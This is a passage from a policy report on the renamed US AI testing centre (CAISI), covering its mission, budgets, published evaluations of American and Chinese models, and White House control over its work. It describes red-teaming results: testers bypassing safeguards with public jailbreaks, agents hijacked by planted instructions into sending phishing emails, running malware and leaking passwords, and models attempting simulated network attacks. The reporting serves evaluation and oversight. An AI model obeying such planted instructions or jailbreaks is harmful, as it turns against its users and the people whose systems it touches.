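These plans are weak evidence of how much work the consortium did. NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs* says that "much" of the previous work will continue and that NIST expected activities to "resume in earnest" in August 2026, which implies a pause. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* reports that NIST had not published records of the group's meetings, goals or accomplishments, and that members may say very little about it themselves. The pause may have set back the consortium's work more than the edits did, since the tasks listed in a notice don't get done if nobody meets to work on them.

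### The centre's mission text

The Safety Institute's written mission changed in substance when it was renamed in June 2025. In August 2024 NIST described the institute's purpose as advancing "the science of AI safety" and addressing the risks of advanced AI systems. The mission that the U.S. Department of Commerce published with the new name has six duties, none of which mentions safety. Several had no counterpart in the older description, including tracking international competition in AI and opposing foreign regulation of American technology.

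The autumn 2026 version has the same six duties in the same order. Apart from changing "AI" to "SI", NIST made only one notable edit. In the 2025 text, the centre was to work with the Information Technology Laboratory to help industry develop standards and to seek American dominance of them, but the new text names "NIST staff" instead in both places. This probably doesn't mean that the laboratory will close, because it still appears in the organisation chart proposed in NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission*. Of the name changes, the one to "Super Intelligence" is therefore the closest to purely cosmetic.

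Even the June 2025 rewrite left part of the testing programme in place. The Safety Institute had published experiments on agent hijacking in January 2025, and the centre's slides of March 2026 still list that work. The slides also list the centre as the founder of TRAINS, a taskforce through which it tests models with agencies such as the Department of Energy and the National Security Agency. The Safety Institute set up that taskforce in November 2024. The rapid evaluations of Chinese models are a clearer addition, and they follow directly from the new mission and the AI Action Plan.

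### Ten million dollars a year

FedScoop reported that the centre received $10 million in fiscal 2026, which ran from October 2025 to September 2026, and the same amount in each of the two years before. Fiscal 2024 fell entirely under the "safety" name and fiscal 2026 almost entirely under "standards and innovation". The regular budget therefore stayed the same after "safety" was dropped from the name, although inflation has reduced what the money buys.

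The instructions that came with the money did change. MeriTalk's *Congress Unveils $180B 'Minibus' Funding Deal* reported that, for fiscal 2026, Congress directed NIST to evaluate American and Chinese AI capabilities as well as foreign models. Congress also set a minimum for NIST's AI research funding but a maximum for the centre's share of it. Federal Budget IQ quotes the agreement as providing "no less than" $55 million for the research as a whole and "up to" $10 million of that for the centre.

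Transformer put the centre's funding for 2026 at about $15 million, made up of its appropriation and half of a two-year, $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, which the General Services Administration runs to help federal agencies update their technology. According to MeriTalk's *Senate Appropriators Back $5M in TMF Funding, Match House Proposal*, the fund required agencies to repay at least half of a new investment from February 2024, and since May 2025 it has preferred full repayment. The terms of the centre's loan do not appear to be public, but full repayment would equal a year's appropriation.

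NIST did not commit all its AI money in 2025, so appropriations are an imperfect guide to how much work it did. Its budget submission shows $51 million for AI that year but only $38.2 million in obligations (money committed to salaries, contracts and other costs). That is 75 per cent, compared with 97 per cent for quantum science and 98 per cent for biotechnology. NIST also filled only 67 of its 81 full-time-equivalent AI posts. It gives no reason for the shortfall, but possible causes include trouble with hiring and late contracts. It expected to make up the shortfall in 2026, with obligations of $70 million against an appropriation of $56 million.

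### The request for fiscal 2027

The White House has since asked for a large increase. AI was the only part of NIST for which it proposed new programme money, as some of the agency's larger lines show:

| Budget line | Fiscal 2026 | Request for fiscal 2027 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence | $56.0 million | $73.0 million | +30% |
| Cybersecurity and privacy | $88.0 million | $85.0 million | −3% |
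| Fundamental and applied metrology | $253.1 million | $204.5 million | −19% |
| Quantum science | $90.0 million | $62.0 million | −31% |
| Biotechnology | $57.4 million | $38.0 million | −34% |

People who want NIST to be primarily a measurement laboratory should find this table worrying, because the request would fund more AI tests while cutting the basic measurement research the agency is known for.

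All the new AI money would go to the centre. NIST's budget submission puts the centre's total at $27 million, while the slides in *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) put it at $28 million, probably because the two treat inflation differently. The submission first adjusts the $56 million for AI to $56.9 million and then counts an increase of $16.1 million. The slides seem to start from the unadjusted figure and count an increase of $17 million. Both give the centre a base of $11 million, slightly more than the $10 million Congress named.

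NIST would spend about $11 million of the increase on rapid tests of American and foreign systems, covering their performance, vulnerabilities and threats to national security. The other $5 million would pay for research and published evaluations "promoting frontier AI that protects free speech and American values". That $5 million, equal to half the centre's current appropriation, is the clearest case of a framing tied to a specific sum. The Safety Institute is very unlikely to have requested it in those words.

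The request also lists 34 new posts at NIST, including five for AI evaluation scientists and two for specialists in offensive hacking. None of the job titles suggests a social scientist, although ARIA's team included several. All but three administrative posts would pay about $144,000 or $169,000 a year. Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told Congress in July 2026 that the people the centre needs can easily earn more at private companies.

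Salaries and benefits would take a little under a third of the increase in the first year, when NIST expects the posts to be filled for only part of the year. Much of the rest would go to contracts, equipment and other services, so the number of testers would not grow in proportion to the budget.

The justification for the request is mostly about competitiveness, and the stated aim is to advance "America's technological and marketplace dominance over foreign competitors". But advocates of security or safety would also fund some of the work it describes, such as tests for cyber, chemical and biological threats. Officials seem to have kept much of the testing and changed the argument for funding it.

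Congress does not appear to have settled the matter by 5 December. The House's draft would give NIST's laboratories $725 million, excluding projects chosen by members of Congress, which is slightly less than the White House requested and 14 per cent below the 2026 level. The Senate committee's draft, *Making appropriations for the Departments of Commerce and Justice, Science, and Related Agencies* (2026), is dated 12 November, six weeks after the fiscal year began. For now the centre has a request for $27 million and an appropriation of $10 million.

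### Larger sums for adopting AI

Longterm Wiki's *NIST and AI Safety* reports that NIST committed $20 million to two AI centres with MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centres for the federal government. One works on AI in manufacturing and the other on protecting critical infrastructure. The $20 million is twice what the testing centre gets in a year, though it is a single award and partly serves security.

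The Genesis Mission, a government-wide effort to speed up scientific research with AI, is far bigger. In March 2026 the Department of Energy offered $293 million to teams working on more than 20 problems in areas such as nuclear energy and biotechnology. Liu (2026) reports in *Trump's $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds* that Darío Gil, who leads the mission, presented it as part of a competition with China. By July the administration had announced more than $5 billion in commitments from over 15 agencies, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Administration Commits Over $5B To Genesis Mission Targeting Cancer, Chips, And Quantum Computing*.

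The $5 billion is about 500 times the centre's appropriation. The comparison shows how much more the administration will spend on using AI than on testing it. It is a poor measure of how the name change affected the Safety Institute's budget, because the money comes from many agencies and pays for cancer research and supercomputers as well as AI.

### One-eighth or one-sixth of Britain's budget

Press reports differ on how the centre's budget compares with that of the UK AI Security Institute, which has £66 million a year. An Associated Press story that ABC News carried in November 2026 put the institute's budget at about eight times the centre's. Transformer had put it at almost six times in July. The two figures can both be right, because Transformer counted the loan as part of the centre's funding.

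At $1.33 to the pound, £66 million is about $88 million. The ratio then depends on what counts as the American budget:

| American sum | Amount | UK AISI's budget is larger by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| The centre's appropriation | $10 million | 8.8 |
| The appropriation and half the loan | $15 million | 5.9 |
| The centre's total under the 2027 request | $27 million | 3.3 |
| All of NIST's AI work in fiscal 2026 | $56 million | 1.6 |

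The first row is the best guide to what the centre can count on every year, and the second to what it could spend in 2026. The two countries look much more alike in the last row, but that row includes work on standards and ordinary applications that the British institute mostly doesn't do.

Staff numbers are harder to compare. UK AISI has more than 100 technical staff, and Transformer reported that the institute had over three times as many people as the American centre. NIST's budget lists 93 posts for all its AI work in fiscal 2026 without showing how many belong to the centre. A headcount would also exclude the expertise that the centre can draw on from other agencies through TRAINS.

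### Who says the centre needs more

Many people think the centre has too little money, but few have named a figure. In April 2026 Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 25 other organisations asked the House for more than the previous year's $55 million and $10 million, but did not suggest an amount. The signatories included groups focused on AI safety, but they based their case mostly on American innovation, competitiveness and the AI Action Plan, evidently because they thought this would work better with a Republican Congress.

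The figure of $100 million a year comes mainly from Representative Jay Obernolte, who told Kratsios in July that he believed the centre would eventually need close to that amount. He also said that nobody could yet know exactly what it would need. The same figure appears in a broader AI bill that he drafted with Representative Lori Trahan, so the two are not independent estimates. The figure is near what Britain spends, but Obernolte does not appear to have published a calculation behind it.

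The $20 million in Obernolte's security bill is a ceiling set by the Appropriations Committee, not an estimate of need. According to Transformer, a House rule prevents a bill from authorising more than that ceiling. Charlie Bullock, of the Institute for Law and AI, thought the money would let the centre continue roughly what it does now, "maybe a little bit better". Kratsios agreed that the centre could use more resources but named no amount in the exchange FedScoop reported.

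NIST's $27 million is the best-documented figure, because the agency attached a list of posts, a breakdown of costs and a target for results. With the increase, the centre would publish eight reports on leading models in fiscal 2027 instead of four. But the White House approves such requests before Congress sees them, so $27 million is the amount the administration would support and may be less than the staff would have asked for.

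### Other causes

The effect of the new names is hard to judge mainly because the government also changed. Trump's appointees renamed the centre, rewrote its mission and proposed its budget, so comparing 2024 with 2026 measures the combined effect of all these changes. Britain is a somewhat cleaner test because the same government was in office before and after the renaming. Its institute stopped claiming to work on bias but continued to study loss of control, which suggests that ministers' instructions matter more than the institute's name.

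Some of the threatened job cuts at NIST had little to do with AI. In February 2025, when the Safety Institute still had its old name, Fortune (2025) relayed reports that the administration was about to dismiss up to 500 of NIST's roughly 3,400 employees. Biometric Update later put the number of planned dismissals at 497, including 74 postdoctoral researchers and more than half the staff of a programme to support American chip-making. The Safety Institute had also lost its director by then, but it narrowly avoided large cuts.

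The centre's old name, still in use when the White House proposed cutting NIST's budget for fiscal 2026, is unlikely to explain the proposal, which also had other targets. The administration asked for $325 million less than the year before and complained that NIST had funded teaching materials that promoted "a radical climate agenda", as MeriTalk reported. Congress rejected the cut. The request for fiscal 2027, made after the centre was renamed, again sought less money for most of NIST.

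Between fiscal 2025 and 2026, posts in NIST's laboratory programmes fell by 8 per cent, from 2,675 to 2,450, while AI posts rose from 81 to 93. The new framing may have helped protect the AI posts, since the administration could defend "standards and innovation" more easily than "safety". But AI also became much more important over the same period, and Congress wanted NIST to do more on it, so a Safety Institute might well have grown too.

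The centre's leadership problems in 2026 also had separate causes. In April the White House removed the centre's new director, Collin Burns, after four days. Transformer attributed this partly to the administration's dislike of Anthropic, where Burns had worked. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned within months, and the head of NIST now also runs the centre. Whatever its name, a small organisation can lose a good deal of work to such turnover.

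### What the budget leaves out

None of these documents shows how much NIST spends on each type of evaluation. The submission gives a total for AI and a figure for the centre, but it does not divide the centre's existing $11 million among cyber tests, biological tests, agent hijacking and Chinese models. It also does not divide the proposed $11 million for rapid testing, which would pay for both a search for a backdoor in a Chinese model and a test of whether an American model helps with bioweapons.

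ARIA has no budget line of its own either, and the roughly 20 people who worked on its pilot all had other duties. The budget therefore does not show whether NIST moved money from fairness to security after March 2025, or whether it had ever spent much on fairness.

Staff time would be more informative than dollars. Suppose a centre of 30 people had ten working on biological risks in both 2024 and 2026, but moved six others from tests of accidents to tests of Chinese models. Its appropriation and its spending on biology would be the same in both years. Only a table of staff hours by subject would show that, under the new framing, the centre had moved a fifth of its staff time from accidents to Chinese models. NIST could publish such a table each year without revealing anything about a company's model.

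## What the published model tests measured under each framing

The reports published on particular models are the best guide to how the testers spent their time, since there is no table of staff hours. The Safety Institute published two with its British counterpart in late 2024, both on American models. The institute was later renamed a centre, without "safety" in the name, and since September 2025 it has reported mainly on Chinese models. All these reports include tests of hacking. The larger changes were in whose models the centre covered and how it compared them with others.

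### The joint tests of late 2024

US AISI and UK AISI tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet before Anthropic released it on 22 October 2024, and o1 before OpenAI released it on 5 December. They gave each developer their findings before the release and published a summary a few weeks after it. *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* covers biology, hacking, software and AI development, and safeguards. *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* covers the same areas except safeguards. The institutes compared the upgraded Sonnet with GPT-4o, o1-preview and its own predecessor. They compared o1 with those three models and the upgraded Sonnet.

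| Tester and task | Upgraded Sonnet | Best comparison model | o1 | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US: public hacking challenges | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| UK: hacking tasks at "apprentice" level | 36% | 29% | 36% | 46% |
| US: improving a machine-learning model (100% = the best that people achieved) | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |
| UK: software engineering | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
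| UK: general reasoning | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

Some of these gaps mean very little. The American hacking test had 40 challenges, so Sonnet's 13 solutions were only one fewer than the best comparison model's 14. o1's result is more informative, because the 18 challenges it solved included every one that any comparison model had solved, plus three in cryptography that none of them had. Scores also changed between the two tests. The upgraded Sonnet averaged 57 per cent on the machine-learning tasks in the first report, and a month later the best of o1's comparison models averaged 49. Unless the Americans left Sonnet out of the second test, chance or a change of set-up lowered its average by at least eight points.

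For biology, the US institute used LAB-Bench, a public set of multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory research. Sonnet did worse than human experts on everything except reading tables. When the testers gave it bioinformatics software, it beat the experts on questions about DNA and protein sequences. The UK institute did not publish its biology results for either model. Both institutes got past Sonnet's safeguards without much trouble, and the US institute mostly used publicly available jailbreaks.

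A security programme would have funded nearly all of these tests. Experts from the National Security Agency helped with o1's hacking tests, and the Department of Homeland Security helped with the biology tests. Both institutes had "safety" in their names, but neither report includes tests of how often a model misbehaves unprompted or whether it treats groups of people differently.

The safety purpose is easier to see in the design of the tests. In the full technical report on Sonnet, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) warned readers not to use the comparisons to rank models. Staff had tuned their agent software, which lets a model use tools and work in many steps, to suit Sonnet. This makes sense for estimating how dangerous a new model could be, since a criminal would also look for the set-up that works best. But it puts the comparison models at a disadvantage, and the testers did not adjust for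 what each model cost to run. The institutes also warned that the results did not show whether Sonnet was safe to release.

### Five reports on Chinese models

To find out which country is ahead, a tester has to give every model the same software and the same budget. CAISI did this in its later work, sometimes reusing tasks from earlier tests. The 40 hacking challenges of 2024 came from the Cybench benchmark, which CAISI used again a year later to test Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Kimi scored 40 per cent and OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 73.5 per cent.

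The centre's five main reports on Chinese models differ a good deal in what they cover:

| Models and date of report | Capability | Cost | Agent hijacking | Harmful requests | Political censorship | Adoption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 (September 2025) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Kimi K2 Thinking (December 2025) | Yes | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (May 2026) | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | No |
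| GLM-5.2, from Z.ai (July 2026) | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Kimi K3, with UK AISI (July 2026) | Hacking only | No | No | Hacking only | No | No |

Only the first report covers everything in the table. It compares three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. By July 2026 the centre had dropped cost, censorship and adoption, the subjects that fit the competitiveness framing best. The remaining tests look much like those of 2024, with agent hijacking added.

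The centre has not explained the change, but speed may have been a factor. It finished assessing GLM-5.2 about three weeks after the model's release. The centre took one week to assess Kimi K3, working with UK AISI before Moonshot had released the weights.

### How far behind the Chinese models are

In the September 2025 report, the best American model beat DeepSeek's best on almost every benchmark, with the largest gaps in software engineering and hacking. By May 2026 the centre was also measuring the gap in months, and it reported that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the leading American models (CAISI, 2026).

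The centre scored the ability of 35 AI models from their results on 16 benchmarks, using a statistical method like the one in *NIST AI 800-3*. Every 400 extra points multiply a model's odds of solving a task by ten. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro 800, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 14 times as high. On a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro has a 50 per cent chance of solving, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93 per cent of the time.

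DeepSeek's own figures put V4 Pro only about two months behind. The disagreement comes mostly from the choice of tests:

| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| PortBench: rewriting programs in another computer language (private) | 78% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2: abstract puzzles (mostly private) | 79% | 46% |
| GPQA-Diamond: graduate science questions (public) | 96% | 90% |
| OTIS-AIME-2025: school mathematics competition (public) | 100% | 97% |

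One possible explanation is that DeepSeek's training data included some of the public questions. Another is that the public tests are now too easy to separate good models. The centre chose its benchmarks before it saw the results, so it did not pick them afterwards to make DeepSeek look bad, but the list could still have happened to suit American models.

Critics have objected more to the trend in the centre's chart, which seemed to show American models widening their lead over Chinese ones, than to the scores. The Decoder, in *China is falling behind in the AI race*, suspected a political agenda and pointed to an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, on which the gap had stayed roughly constant. UK AISI found that open models were catching up with closed ones in hacking. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, quotes its estimate that recent open models trail by 4 to 7 months, down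 from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025.

The American and British findings can both be true, because a gap in points can grow while a gap in months shrinks. If the leading models gain 10 points a month, a rival eight months behind trails by 80 points. If the gain rises to 20 points a month, a rival only five months behind trails by 100. The gap in months is probably the better measure for a government worried about when a dangerous ability will become freely available, while the gap in points is more useful to a company choosing a model today.

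British and US government testers agreed closely about GLM-5.2's hacking ability, although the British body is named for security and the American one, CAISI, for standards and innovation. The British testers compared models on 70 narrow tests of hacking skill and found that GLM-5.2 came closest to Claude Opus 4.6, which was 4.3 months older. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) also matched the model's hacking ability to that of Claude Opus 4.6. The two bodies share methods, so their results are not fully independent.

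Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that two private firms, Graphistry and Semgrep, had found GLM-5.2 about level with leading American models at investigating attacks and finding vulnerabilities. GLM-5.2 did worse on ExploitBench, the benchmark the centre used to test how well models turn a known flaw into a working attack. It scored 21 per cent, compared with 38 for Opus 4.8 and 41 for GPT-5.5. A company that wants a cheap tool for its security team would care more about the private tests.

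### The choice of comparison models

The highest American score on ExploitBench in the GLM-5.2 report was 57 per cent, from Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Six days after publishing that report, the centre and UK AISI released their joint test of Kimi K3. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives K3's score as 32 per cent, against 76 for the leading American models. K3 therefore did better than GLM-5.2 but trailed the American models by 44 points, compared with 36 for GLM-5.2. The gap widened mainly because the American models in the comparison were much stronger.

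*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (UK AISI and CAISI, 2026) compares Kimi K3 with American systems that it identifies only as the "most cyber-capable" models. The American models solved the hardest stage of ExploitBench, which gives an attacker control of the target, on an average of 20 of 41 tasks, while Kimi K3 did not solve it on any. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, the leading American models reached step 28.5 on average, Kimi K3 step 17 and GLM-5.2 step 11. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, although nobody was defending the simulated network.

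The testers turned off the outer safeguards on the American models to measure their full ability. This is the right comparison for judging which country has the stronger technology. But a criminal would have to get past those safeguards, while anyone can download an open-weight model. GLM-5.2, which was already available, is the best comparison for judging how much Kimi K3 adds to the threat. The report includes both comparisons but leads with the one with the American models.

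A low hacking score is also weak evidence about Kimi K3's other abilities, which the two institutes did not test. The Decoder suggested that Moonshot may have trained K3 on answers from Anthropic's models. If so, K3 would have learned less from those answers about hacking than about ordinary programming, because Anthropic's filters block advanced requests about hacking. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, has accused Moonshot of copying Anthropic's models in this way.

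The cost finding depends just as much on the choice of comparison model. In its summary of the September 2025 report, NIST stated that DeepSeek models cost more to use than comparable American ones. It based this on one American model that cost 35 per cent less than DeepSeek's best model for similar results. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) identifies the American model as GPT-5 mini.

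Crypto News Navigator's *The US government labels DeepSeek a national security risk* objected that DeepSeek had just released newer models and cut its prices by more than half. If a job cost $100 on the old DeepSeek model and $65 on GPT-5 mini, halving DeepSeek's price would cut the $100 to $50 and reverse the finding. The article also complained that the centre had not mentioned that users can run DeepSeek's models on their own computers. The centre could hardly have tested models released as it was publishing, but price findings can go out of date within days.

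By May 2026 the result had changed. The centre excluded American models that were much weaker than DeepSeek V4 Pro or much more expensive per token (the short unit of text by which developers charge), which left only GPT-5.4 mini. DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks, ranging from 53 per cent cheaper to 41 per cent more expensive. The centre published this result even though it did not favour American industry, which is some evidence against the charge that politics dictated the results.

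The wide range is partly due to the price list:

| Price per million tokens | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| New input | $1.74 | $0.75 |
| Input the model has already processed | $0.0145 | $0.075 |
| Output | $3.48 | $4.50 |

Reading a new document of 100,000 tokens and writing 20,000 tokens about it costs 24 cents with DeepSeek V4 Pro and 17 cents with GPT-5.4 mini. An agent working in many small steps might instead read 20,000 new tokens, reread a total of one million tokens of earlier text, and write 20,000. That costs 12 cents with DeepSeek V4 Pro and 18 cents with GPT-5.4 mini. A tester can therefore make either model look cheaper by choosing the task. The centre also compared costs only on tasks that both models solved, which leaves out the money a buyer would spend on failed attempts.

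### Hijacking and harmful requests

Security was the DeepSeek models' weakest area in the September 2025 tests. Agents built on R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, were 12 times as likely to follow an attacker's planted instructions as agents built on leading American models. In simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away passwords. With a common jailbreak, R1-0528 answered 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models.

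These large differences do not show that a model is insecure because it is Chinese. All three DeepSeek models had open weights, but only one of the four American models did, OpenAI's gpt-oss. A developer can add filters around a model it keeps on its own servers, but it cannot make others use those filters if it releases the weights.

The centre tried 31 publicly known hijacking attacks on GLM-5.2, with four malicious goals and instructions hidden in emails, calendar entries or documents. None succeeded. Because developers can train models to resist public attacks, the centre also ran software that kept generating new ones. GLM-5.2 resisted these attacks for longer than the other open models in the test, but not as long as the closed American ones. This second test covered only one malicious goal and one place to hide the instructions.

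GLM-5.2's safeguards against misuse depended on whether a request looked malicious. It refused most of the 30 openly malicious hacking requests the centre wrote, even when the testers used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. But it refused none of the ten ExploitBench tasks, which asked it to build working attacks without giving a criminal motive. It also answered more sensitive questions about biology than the American models did. The centre graded those answers for compliance and detail but not for accuracy, so the result does not show that they would have helped anyone make a weapon.

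All these refusal rates are best cases for an open-weight model. The centre pointed out that someone who downloads GLM-5.2 can retrain it to stop refusing, but did not test a version retrained this way. The published rates describe how the model responds to a casual user who types a request. A security programme focused on capable groups would measure what the model can do once the refusals are gone.

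FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes DualChem, a newer test of how models handle ambiguous requests. Scale AI developed it with the centre under a partnership announced in February 2025, when the centre was still the Safety Institute. Its 600 questions are about chemistry that could be used for good or bad ends. Scale ran about 30 leading models and found that they usually answered even when they recognised a question as potentially dangerous. The best models were right about two-thirds of the time. The centre was renamed before the test was published, but the test's purpose fits either name.

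### Censorship, adoption and the charge of politics

The centre's test of political censorship checks whether a model repeats narratives of the Chinese Communist Party. i-HLS reports that the first version had 190 questions, in English and Chinese. DeepSeek's models gave four times as many inaccurate party narratives as the American ones. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) reports rates of 5 and 12 per cent for DeepSeek and 2 to 3 per cent for the American models. The difference is real, but "four times as many" may make the repetition sound more pervasive than it was, because most of DeepSeek's answers did not repeat the party line.

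Kimi K2 Thinking's answers agreed with about 26 per cent of the party's talking points in Chinese, 7 per cent in English, and very few in Spanish or Arabic. A Chinese-speaking student in California might therefore notice much more of this than a company in Madrid would. The centre had expanded its list of questions by then, so these rates are not comparable with DeepSeek's.

Someone concerned with trustworthiness could support this test, since censorship keeps people from accurate information. But the test measures only slant towards one foreign party. A model that repeated an American administration's false claims would get a perfect score. The centre would also need questions about American politics to apply the "ideological neutrality" that the White House demands of American models.

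The centre measured adoption mostly by counting downloads. Downloads of DeepSeek's models rose by nearly 1,000 per cent between January and September 2025. In its first month, Kimi K2 Thinking had a tenth as many downloads from Hugging Face as DeepSeek R1 had in its first month, and less than a twentieth as many as gpt-oss. Download counts are a rough measure, because a student who tries a model once and a company that serves it to a million customers may each count as one. They are useful for following competition between countries but don't show whether a model is good or dangerous.

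Critics objected most sharply to the way the September 2025 report mixed technical results with national rivalry. The South China Morning Post noted in *Chinese AI models deemed a security risk by new US government report* (2025) that the report called the Chinese models "adversary AI". Lutnick said that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was dangerous. Hartford, a developer, called the evaluation "a political hit piece disguised as science" in the essay *The Demonization of DeepSeek* and complained that there was no evidence of backdoors or stolen data.

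Hartford's complaint does not affect the hijacking results, since an attacker can hijack an agent without a backdoor. It is stronger against Lutnick's conclusion. Three models from one company could not show that foreign AI in general is dangerous, and GLM-5.2's better results in 2026 are a good reason to judge models one at a time. The centre's later titles are also more restrained, using "Evaluation of" and "Assessment of" instead of "Shortcomings and Risks". The GLM-5.2 report says the model was probably the most capable open one when it was released.

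### What is known of the unpublished tests

OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in August 2024 to give the Safety Institute access to major new models before and after release. The joint tests of Sonnet and o1 followed within months. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements in May 2026. Transformer reported that the Commerce Department removed its description of the May agreements from its website that month without giving a reason.

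By then the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations but published full reports on only a handful of models. The two counts may use different units, so they cannot show what share of the work stayed private. But the centre has published no full report on a named American model since o1. Transformer reported that the centre appears to have tested an Anthropic model days before the government blocked access to the model. Those results are not public.

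The centre's reports on Chinese models include some figures for American ones. An appendix to the GLM-5.2 assessment gives scores for Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, including hacking scores with the outer safeguards off. It has no comparable table of results on misaligned behaviour or unequal treatment. If the centre ran such tests on those models, it has not published the results.

Developers sometimes disclose a little more. In September 2025 OpenAI credited the centre with finding two previously unknown vulnerabilities in its ChatGPT agent, which the company then fixed. Such disclosures depend on the developer. Anthropic's *Claude 3 Model Card October Addendum* acknowledges both governments' tests of the upgraded Sonnet. OpenAI mentioned the two institutes' tests in its report on o1 but left out the results, which readers had to get from the institutes.

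### Britain's test results

UK AISI still works on autonomous capabilities and foundational safety research, including alignment, under its security name. It also publishes detailed results for named American models. AppSec Adventures' *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026) summarises one of its reports, on a model that Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026. Mythos Preview solved 73 per cent of expert-level hacking challenges, none of which any model had solved before April 2025. It was also the first model to complete the 32-step network attack later used on Kimi K3. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and reached step 22 on average, compared with step 16 for Opus 4.6, the next best model.

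Defenders can use such numbers to estimate how much time they have. Kimi K3, an open-weight model, averaged 17 steps in July, roughly matching Opus 4.6, which was released five months earlier. The AI Security Institute warned against assuming the gap will keep shrinking, because the trend does not show whether open models will repeat the larger jumps of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

Transformer found that the developers' reports on GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable credit UK AISI, but not the American centre, with discovering vulnerabilities. This is weaker evidence of better British testing than it looks, because developers decide what to publish and the centre may have reported flaws in confidence. The centre's work on the ChatGPT agent shows that it could find vulnerabilities.

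Resources probably explain some of the difference. UK AISI has far more money and staff, so some of its people can attack a new American model while others test a Chinese one, whereas the centre may have to choose. The centre also lost two directors in 2026, and Transformer reported that in June the administration stopped it from publishing assessments. These factors have little to do with whether a body's name contains "safety", "security" or "standards". When the two bodies tested Kimi K3 together, they used the same tasks and signed the same conclusions.

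Where the purpose does matter is in the choice of comparison, reader and measure. Suppose a foreign company releases the weights of a model that writes software, answers medical questions and can work as an agent. A small team with time for one main study might plan it in any of these ways:

| View | First question | Comparison | Main measure | Main reader | What is left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
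| Safety | Could it do serious harm even when nobody is attacking it? | Other models doing the same work within the same limits | How often it takes harmful actions unprompted, and how bad they are | Organisations that plan to run it as an agent | Its price and popularity |
| Security | What could an attacker do with it after removing its safeguards? | The best tools attackers can already download | Extra success at hacking or weapons-related tasks | Security agencies and network defenders | Wrong medical advice given by accident |
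| Trustworthiness | Whom does it serve badly? | Patients from different groups, in the clinic where they would use it | Differences in error rates between groups | Regulators, clinics and patients | Which country's models are ahead |
| Competitiveness | Will customers choose it over American models? | American models of similar quality and price | Cost per completed task, and number of users | Buyers and trade officials | Harm to people who are not customers |
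| Measurement science | How far can anyone trust its scores? | Repeated runs, new questions and other laboratories' results | Margins of error and signs of contamination or cheating | Other testers | Which of its abilities matter most |

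## Who controls the tests and who sees the results

A clinic choosing a model, or a company defending its network, can use the centre's tests only if someone publishes the results. In 2026 the White House and the security agencies gained more control over publication and over who ran the centre. Most of this happened while the centre still had "standards and innovation" in its name, so the name did not determine who was in charge. The shift more likely happened because the administration had begun to treat the newest models as a threat to national security.

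### From April to November 2026

In April the White House asked Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, to resign days after he became the centre's director. *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal story carried by Hindustan Times in June, reports that some officials attributed the request to the administration's feud with Anthropic. Chris Fall, a Commerce Department adviser and former head of the Department of Energy's Office of Science, took over in April.

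At about that time, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick invited two White House officials, science adviser Michael Kratsios and national cyber director Sean Cairncross, to help manage the centre, according to a Commerce official who spoke to the news site The Information. CNA relayed the story in October. If the official was right, the White House was helping to run the centre before anyone told the centre to stop publishing.

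In May the centre announced that it would test models from Google, Microsoft and xAI. White House officials told it to take the announcement down while they finished an executive order.

Trump signed that order, number 14409, on 2 June. Republican senator Ted Budd (2026) described in a letter how it divides the work. The Treasury Secretary and the heads of the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency must develop a "classified benchmarking process" for models' hacking ability. They also decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides when to share the assessments with developers and researchers.

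Some officials were upset because they thought the order gave a new group work that the centre was already doing. Within days, Cairncross and others told the centre to stop publishing its assessments of models while agencies carried out the order. The centre went on testing, but Transformer judged that its evaluations had little influence when the government decided to block Anthropic's Mythos and Fable. That decision resulted from a struggle among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders.

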